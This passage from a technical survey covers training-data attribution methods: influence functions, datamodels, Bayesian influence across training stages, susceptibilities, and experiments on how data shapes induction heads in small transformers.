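Finding the group of examples with the largest effect is a different problem from predicting the effect of a given group. A researcher who scores every example and takes the highest-scoring ones, as Chen, Luo and Pan did, assumes that those examples form the group with the largest effect. Hu and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail even in linear regression, when the scores are exact leave-one-out effects. In one case they give, two points with large errors have the largest individual effects, but removing two high-leverage points that are similar to each other changes the prediction more.

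Adaptive selection is a partial remedy. The researcher removes only the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates the scores and repeats the process until the group is large enough. Each new set of scores reflects the earlier removals, which prevents some errors caused by cancellation. Adaptive selection was tested on the strength of concrete, artificial waveforms and handwritten digits, with a small neural network for the digits. At every group size tested, the groups it found were more influential on average than those found by ranking all the examples once.

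Adaptive selection cannot find an important group of examples if no member's individual score reveals the group's importance. In the threshold example with 1,000 sequences, every initial score is zero, so the scores provide no basis for choosing any of them. The procedure can also start with the wrong example and never correct the mistake. For large models, retraining after every removal would take too much compute to be practical.

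If the slope of $f$ is zero, every example has a score of zero, so a single round of scores cannot guide the search. Hu and colleagues point out that this happens when $f$ is the training loss, which is already at its minimum, or the distance the weights move from their original values. In both cases, removing any large group of examples would still change $f$.

Heo and colleagues included interactions without retraining the model after each choice. Their method adds one example at a time and lowers the rating of candidates that would move the model in the same direction as the examples already chosen. They used it to select training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. From a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, they chose 13,534, or 5%, separately for each of seven tasks, trained the model on them and tested it. Four of the tasks and the overall averages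 were:

| Selection method | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Algebra (AQuA) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Reading (SQuAD) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest additive scores | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| Scores with interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The two influence methods used the same model and the same gradients, so the difference between them comes from the interaction term. Calculating that term added less than a minute to selection time for each task. Choosing the examples with the highest additive scores did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks, though only slightly on two of them.

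A smaller experiment with handwritten digits suggests why. When the researchers selected digits by their additive scores, small selections contained only a few of the ten classes. The selected examples were individually useful but too similar to each other. Including the interaction term kept the selection about as varied as a random one. The researchers did not compare their method with a simple rule for keeping the selection varied, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in Llama required estimating interactions. On arithmetic, two methods that chose examples by their similarity to the task did better, at about 58%.

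### Fitting a linear function to many training runs

Ilyas and colleagues gave additive scores a stronger defence in 2022 with a method they called datamodels. They do not extrapolate from one trained model. Instead, they train many models, each on a random subset containing a proportion $p$ of the examples, and fit a linear function to the results:

$$f(x)\approx\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\,x_i$$

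Here $x_i$ is 1 if the subset contains example $i$ and 0 otherwise. These linear functions often predict a deep network's output well for new random subsets, although one would expect the output to depend on the training data in a far more complicated way.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out exactly what the linear function leaves out. Any quantity that depends on the training subset can be written as a sum with one term for every possible group $T$ of examples:

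$$f(x)=\sum_{T}\hat f_T\prod_{i\in T}\frac{x_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The number $\hat f_T$ is the part of the result that depends on the members of $T$ jointly and that no smaller group can account for. A linear function can reproduce the terms for the empty group and for single examples. Its best coefficient for example $i$ equals the average effect of adding that example to a random subset. The average squared error that remains is

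$$\sum_{|T|\ge 2}\hat f_T^{\,2}$$

which is the combined size of all the interactions between two or more examples.

The researchers also explain why this remainder is often small. Suppose someone trains models on two random subsets that overlap slightly more than they would by chance. If the results are nearly the same, $f$ cannot depend much on particular combinations of examples, because most combinations in one subset are missing from the other. The researchers measure this similarity by normalised noise stability, which is the average product of the two results divided by the average square of one result, and is at most 1. If the extra overlap is small, the share of $f$ that a linear function misses is at most about 1 minus this number.

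Saunshi and colleagues measured how strongly image classifiers favoured the correct label on 1,000 test examples. Stability was above 0.9 for about 44% of the examples, so a linear function must account for roughly 90% or more of $f$ in those cases. For images that were hard to classify, stability was low and the linear fit was worse.

However, a good linear fit is informative only if $f$ varies between subsets. If nearly every subset leads to the same confident answer, a linear function with all its coefficients close to zero fits well but doesn't show which examples matter.

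The threshold example shows how much this depends on $p$. If each of the 1,000 sequences has a 50% chance of inclusion, a subset almost never contains 600, so the mechanism almost never forms. At 90%, it almost always forms. In both cases, a linear function fits almost perfectly, with a coefficient of about zero for every sequence. At 60%, the mechanism forms in about half the subsets. The best linear function then explains about 64% of the variation, and each sequence has a coefficient of about 0.026. These coefficients correctly describe the average effect of one sequence in subsets of about 600. But using them to estimate the effect of removing 500 sequences from the full corpus gives a drop in $f$ of about 13, when $f$ can fall by at most 1.

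Datamodels provide evidence that, for many outputs of trained classifiers, the effects of examples add up fairly well on average over random subsets of a given size. This evidence does not extend to a deliberately chosen group of near-duplicates, because a random subset would rarely leave out the whole group.

Hu and colleagues raise a related concern about the linear datamodeling score, a common measure for comparing attribution methods. The score is based on the assumption that effects are additive. They ask whether a method that scores well is better or just agrees more closely with that assumption.

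### Wrong sums, thin sums and properties that no example has

Additive scores can mislead for three separate reasons, and second-order methods address only one of them.

The sum of the single-example scores may be the wrong estimate of the effect of removing the examples together, as it is for near-duplicates and for examples on either side of a boundary between classes. Second-order methods, which were designed for this problem, can correct much of the error if the removal changes the model smoothly and not too much, and in the experiments with classifiers they often do. They cannot predict what happens beyond a threshold that the model is still far from reaching. A quadratic formula also has no term for interactions among three or more examples.

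The scores may also add up correctly but each be too small to be informative. Suppose 100,000 sequences contribute equally to an induction head and their effects add up perfectly. Each sequence's score is then 1/100,000 of the total. A ranking of the sequences would mostly reflect errors in estimating such small numbers, and a list of the top ten would be arbitrary. Calculating the interactions between pairs would add about 5 billion more numbers, which would also be practically equal. It is more useful to group the examples by a property they might share, such as the length of their repeated passages, and add up the scores for each group, as Koh and colleagues did with sources of data. The scores can then help to test an explanation, but someone has to suggest the property first.

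The remaining problem is with cross-sequence properties, such as the number of classes or the skew of their frequencies. A sequence's influence score depends on the rest of the data, so it may change with the number of classes, but one cannot tell from the score that this number is the reason.

Additive scores can still predict the effect of a small change in such a property. To make common classes slightly more common, one would increase the weight of their sequences and reduce the weight of the others. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the weight of sequence $i$, the predicted effect is

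$$\Delta f\approx\sum_i \delta_i\,\mathcal I_f(z_i)$$

where $\mathcal I_f(z_i)$ is the influence function. The researcher has to choose the property and work out the weights, and the prediction is reliable only if the changes are small.

Second-order methods extend this slightly. One measure of skew is the probability that two randomly chosen sequences belong to the same class. This is a property of pairs, so pairwise terms could in principle capture its effect. The number of classes is much harder to capture. If each class has 100 sequences, the number of classes falls only when all 100 sequences in a class are removed, so a formula for it would need interactions among 100 examples at a time. There are also no scores for classes that the dataset does not contain, so finding out what happens with more classes requires training models on datasets that have more, as Chan and colleagues did.

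## How influence changes during training, and methods that perturb the distribution

Giving each example a single score can mislead, even if the scores add up perfectly, because an example's effect can change as the model trains. The same example may help the model at one stage and set it back at another. If the two effects cancel, retraining without the example leaves the finished model unchanged, so the example's leave-one-out effect is zero even though it affected training at both stages.

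Influence functions are also limited because they describe the model at only one set of weights. Induction heads form early in training, so a score calculated from the finished model may be of little use for identifying which text helped them form.

### Measuring influence in an unfinished model

The classical influence function is poorly suited to an unfinished model, because it assumes a minimum and an invertible Hessian. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, therefore used the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights:

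$$p(w)\;\propto\;\varphi(w)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i\,\ell_i(w)\Big)$$

Here $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on training example $i$, $\beta_i$ is how heavily that example counts (normally 1) and $\varphi(w)$ is a starting distribution. Weights that fit the data well are more probable. The influence of example $i$ on a quantity $f$ is the rate at which the average of $f$ changes with $\beta_i$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial \beta_i}=\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]-\mathbb{E}[f\,\ell_i]=-\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,f)$$

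If $f$ is the loss on another example $j$, the influence is the negative covariance of the two losses. When changes to the model's weights that lower the loss on one example also tend to lower it on the other, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. A negative influence therefore means that giving one example more weight should reduce the loss on the other.

The formula contains no Hessian, so it also works away from a minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) adapted it to individual checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, and reported that it performs as well as the best classical approximations. To estimate influence, researchers start at a checkpoint and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. They record the losses after every step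 and calculate how they vary together.

### Why influence should change

Lee and colleagues derived two predictions by supposing that the model is moving from one solution, or phase, $U$ to another, $V$. If the two phases have probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, the covariance of two losses is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\pi_U\,\mathrm{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j)+\pi_V\,\mathrm{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j)+\pi_U\pi_V\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

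where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the phases in the average loss on example $i$. The terms with $\mathrm{Cov}_U$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_V$ describe influence within each phase. The last term is the influence between phases, which arises because both losses change when the model switches.

Suppose the switch lowers the loss on both examples by 1. When the phases are equally probable, the between-phase term is $0.5\times0.5\times1\times1=0.25$. When one phase has probability 95%, the term is only 0.0475. Influence may therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and the peak should be largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the phases. If the switch lowers one loss by 1 and raises the other by 1, the term is $-0.25$, and an example that normally helps may temporarily be harmful. The sign can also change permanently if the covariance differs between the phases.

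These predictions apply to an idealised Bayesian learner. Ordinary training follows a single path through the weights, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet connects this process to the Bayesian one. The estimation procedure also keeps the weights close to one checkpoint, so it may never reach the other phase.

### Dog, sparrow and pine

The first test of the predictions used a dataset of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. A network with two linear layers and 50 hidden units has to learn 15 features of each. The network is known to learn broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

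While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog helped it with the sparrow and hindered it with the pine. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog's influence on the sparrow changed from helpful to harmful, even though the data stayed the same.

The effect of a single training step shows why this happens. Let $h$ be the hidden units' response to an object and $r$ the remaining error in its predicted features. Because every object has its own input unit, a small step of size $\eta$ on the dog changes the loss on the sparrow by approximately

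$$-\,\eta\,(h_{\text{dog}}\cdot h_{\text{sparrow}})\,(r_{\text{dog}}\cdot r_{\text{sparrow}})$$

Early in training, the network represents all living things similarly, so the product of the hidden responses is positive for every pair. The dog and the sparrow both need more animal features, so their errors also agree, and a training step on the dog lowers the sparrow's loss. The same step raises the pine's loss because the pine needs plant features instead. Once the network has learned the features that animals share, it still represents the dog and the sparrow similarly, but the dog now needs mammal features and the sparrow needs bird features. A training step on the dog then raises the sparrow's loss.

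Lee and colleagues checked these measurements by retraining the network without the dog and comparing the losses on the other objects throughout training. The differences rose and fell in much the same way as the Bayesian influence function. However, for the main comparison they chose the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining, so the close match is not fully independent confirmation. The classical influence function, with a constant added to the Hessian to make it invertible, gave similar trends.

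They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different points in training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed the network's learning of the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier. They measured these effects only during the removal, so the results don't show how long the benefit or harm lasted.

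Some attribution methods sum an example's effects over many checkpoints. Lee and colleagues point out that effects of opposite sign can cancel in this sum. The sum may correctly predict the effect of removing the example from the whole run, but it doesn't show when in training the example mattered.

### Tokens in induction patterns

Lee and colleagues next measured influence between individual tokens in Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, at several published checkpoints. They used 600 sequences of 55 tokens and sorted the tokens into classes such as word endings, brackets and induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens recurs. They averaged the influence between all tokens of two classes, using the more stable correlations instead of covariances. They call this average a group influence, but it does not measure the effect of retraining without a group.

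Tokens in induction patterns began to help the model predict each other more after about 128 training steps. The effect grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Yin and Steinhardt had found induction heads in Pythia models only after about 1,000 steps, so working induction heads probably don't explain the earliest part of the rise. Opening and closing brackets also helped the model predict each other very early in training, but they soon began to interfere with each other as the model learned to distinguish them.

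The published checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so the researchers trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They measured influence on artificial sequences that had no tokens in common, each with a random first half and a second half that repeated it. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while influence involving the first halves hardly changed. The prefix-matching scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before the jump in influence.

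In this case, two sequences with no tokens in common could strongly influence each other if they shared a pattern of repetition, because the same mechanism predicted both. Before the model developed that mechanism, the sequences had almost no influence on each other.

The measurements alone do not show that repeated text causes the transition. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 3 million weights on text from the Pile for 15,000 steps. They multiplied the loss on tokens in induction patterns by four for one 500-step window, which started at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000, depending on the run. All runs had the same initial weights and data order.

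Without any intervention, the model formed induction heads at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight in the window starting at step 2,000 made little difference to the timing, while in the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 it made the heads form much sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. As the researchers had predicted, the extra weight helped when the measured influence between induction tokens was rapidly becoming more helpful.

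The runs used the same documents and token-weighting rule and differed only in timing, so neither a list of influential documents nor an average repetition rate for the whole run could have predicted their different outcomes. But the experiment compared single runs with one set of initial weights, so the exact boundaries between harmful, neutral and helpful windows are uncertain. Chen, Luo and Pan found that influential sequences are spread evenly over training, but they scored all the sequences with the same weights, so their finding does not contradict this result.

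### How a component responds to a shift in the data

So far the unit of analysis has been an example or a token. Another approach is to estimate how part of a model would respond if the whole data distribution changed slightly, for instance to include a little more program code. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

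Suppose that the data source changes from $q$ to the mixture $(1-h)q+hq'$, where $q'$ could be a source of program code. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the model's loss when only the weights of $C$ vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes with $h$, apart from a constant factor:

$$\chi^C(q')=-\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;L_{q'}-L_q\big)$$

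$L_q$ and $L_{q'}$ are the model's average losses on the two sources. The expression has the same form as the Bayesian influence function, and the two are the same if $\phi_C$ is the loss on a test example and the shift consists of adding one training example.

The susceptibility can also be divided among tokens. Each token $y$ in its context $x$ has its own susceptibility $\chi^C_{xy}$, and the response to the whole shift is their average over the new source:

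$$\chi^C(q')=\sum_{x,y}q'(x,y)\,\chi^C_{xy}$$

The method perturbs a distribution, but its output is still a weighted sum of scores for individual tokens, so it has the same limits as other additive scores.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million weights, two attention-only layers and eight heads per layer. They calculated every head's susceptibility to each of 20,000 tokens from each of several sources of text. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to see which heads responded similarly and to which tokens.

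The largest pattern was a response shared by all the heads, mostly related to where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next largest pattern separated the induction circuit from the other heads, and induction patterns in the data from word endings. This second pattern appeared in four models with different random seeds. It accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the researchers recognised it because earlier work had identified the circuit's heads. The method can associate a known circuit with a kind of text, but this does not show that the text produced the circuit.

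In this work, an induction pattern is a token pair that recurs in the same context and whose second token follows the first no more than 5% of the time across the corpus. The definition therefore depends on both the individual sequence and the corpus as a whole. In a biomedical abstract, the tokens with the strongest association were parts of rare biological terms, starting from their second appearance.

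*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. Tokens with similar susceptibilities formed 510 clusters, such as sentence openings, variable names in mathematics and commas in lists of email addresses. Half the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

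They explain the clusters by dividing each token's susceptibility into contributions from patterns in the data:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly a pair of patterns explains why $y$ follows $x$, and it depends only on the data distribution. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar susceptibilities even if their content differs, which would explain why examples are often interchangeable. However, finding the patterns requires the exact probability of every continuation in the language, which nobody knows, so the formula can be used to interpret the clusters but not to test this explanation.

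### Two induction heads and program code

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely training has to set a model's weights. Consider all weights near the trained ones that raise the loss by less than $\varepsilon$, and let $\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon)$ be the volume they occupy. For small $\varepsilon$, the coefficient $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon)}\approx 2^{-\lambda}$$

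If $\lambda=3$, halving the permitted rise in loss reduces the volume to an eighth. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights barely change the loss.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by varying only the weights of one head and by measuring the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the full training mixture. The coefficient then indicates how much the head's weights matter for that kind of text.

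They studied a two-layer transformer of the kind that Baker and colleagues later used. It had two induction heads with almost the same coefficient on the training mixture. On code from GitHub, one head's coefficient was considerably higher, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Disabling each head in turn supported this. Without the head with the higher coefficient, the model's worst errors tended to involve repeated punctuation and special characters, while the other head mattered more for natural language.

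A prefix-matching score could not have revealed this difference, because it is computed on random tokens. The coefficient indicates what a trained head is useful for, but it doesn't show what formed the head. Wang and colleagues conclude only that code may have influenced the specialised head. Testing this would require training the model with less code and checking whether the head still specialised.

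### Retraining with shifted data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested whether susceptibilities can predict the outcome of retraining. In the same kind of 3-million-weight transformer, they selected the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit. They multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each multiplier.

Multiplying the tokens' training signal by 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Multiplying it by 2 or 4 made the heads form sooner and raised their final prefix-matching scores. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with the highest weighting often had three.

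This is a fixed-content test, because every model read the same text. The result agrees with the Hapax experiment, in which Şahin and colleagues withheld the reward for copying. Unlike Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet did not include a condition that reweighted random tokens. They also did not compare their selection with one that matched repeated pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether susceptibilities add anything to a rule based on repetition.

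Extra weight throughout training made induction heads form sooner, even though it covered the early period when Lee and colleagues had found extra weight harmful in their experiment with timed windows. The later benefit may outweigh the early harm, or the harm may come partly from returning to normal weighting when the window ends. In either case, the effects of separate windows do not reliably predict their combined effect. The two experiments also selected tokens differently, which may explain some of the difference.

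Wang and Murfet tested the approach on another task, in which a transformer has to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. From the training data, they left out all incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting the parentheses. On the omitted strings, a model that checks the nesting scores close to 100%, and one that counts scores close to 0%. The 100 models trained on the original data averaged 31% on these strings.

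The researchers used susceptibilities to find two kinds of training strings that affected the two solutions differently. They wrote programs to generate more of each kind and trained 100 new models on each enlarged dataset. Adding strings that were nearly nested but had an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end reduced average accuracy to 0.4%, so all the models had learned to count. Adding strings with nearly equal counts raised it to 49.7%.

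Here scores for individual examples led to a useful statistical explanation. The researchers identified a property that the high-scoring strings shared, and newly generated strings with that property had the predicted effect. But their account of the mechanism was partly wrong. They expected the strings with nearly equal counts to make the counting solution less likely by raising its learning coefficient. Instead the coefficient fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. The model moved in the intended direction, but for a different reason. The prediction may have failed because it was linear and the change in the data was too large.

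### What depends on sampling

Retraining has confirmed the changes of sign in the eight-object network, the importance of timing for induction heads, the effect of reweighting tokens associated with the induction circuit, and the shift between the two solutions for parentheses. The findings on changing influence between tokens in Pythia-14M, the 510 clusters, and the specialisation of an induction head in code come from measurements of trained models. Disabling heads provides evidence for the specialisation, but no retraining experiment has shown that particular text caused it.

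The measurements also depend on how well the sampling procedure explores the weights around a checkpoint. Baker and colleagues note that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood and that successive samples are correlated. For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues used four chains of 200 steps each, but they found similar trends under all the settings they tried. Estimates of the learning coefficient assume that the model is at a local minimum, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads' coefficients more than their values.

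The retraining experiments on language are also limited by scale, because they used models with only 3 million weights. The clusters persist in models more than 400 times as large, but this shows only that the larger models respond to similar kinds of text. Changing the amount of such text might not affect their mechanisms in the same way.

### Distributions over training runs

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) use "distributional" to refer to the range of models that the same dataset can produce when the initial weights and the order of the data are random. They don't use it to refer to properties of the data, such as burstiness or a Zipfian distribution of words.

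In this approach, an example's influence is the difference between the distribution of outcomes across training runs with the example and the distribution without it. One can compare the averages, the variances or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other. In a small regression problem, the example whose removal most changed the average prediction did not have the largest overall effect. Removing another example barely changed the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

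The researchers also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal would make a classifier's output less variable, and retraining confirmed the prediction. On a concrete-strength dataset, they predicted the range of outcomes after removing a group of examples, and their predictions matched the retrained models more closely than the original models did.

Variance between training runs matters when a dataset is close to the threshold between memorisation and in-context learning, as in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments with about 10,000 items. Removing data might change how many runs end in each outcome without producing any intermediate networks. An average over runs would then describe a network that almost never occurs.

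Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that randomness also explains why influence functions often seem to predict leave-one-out effects badly. The predicted change in the distribution may be correct but too small to detect. Suppose removing one document lowers an average prefix-matching score by 0.001, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. It would take about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. For an effect of 0.05, about eight runs of each kind would be enough.

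They also prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate how the distribution of trained models shifts, even if the loss has many minima. This removes one of the least realistic assumptions in the usual derivation. But the result applies after long training, when the weights have settled near a local minimum. They also tested it on small networks. Induction heads form while the weights are still changing rapidly, so the proof does not justify using influence functions at that stage.
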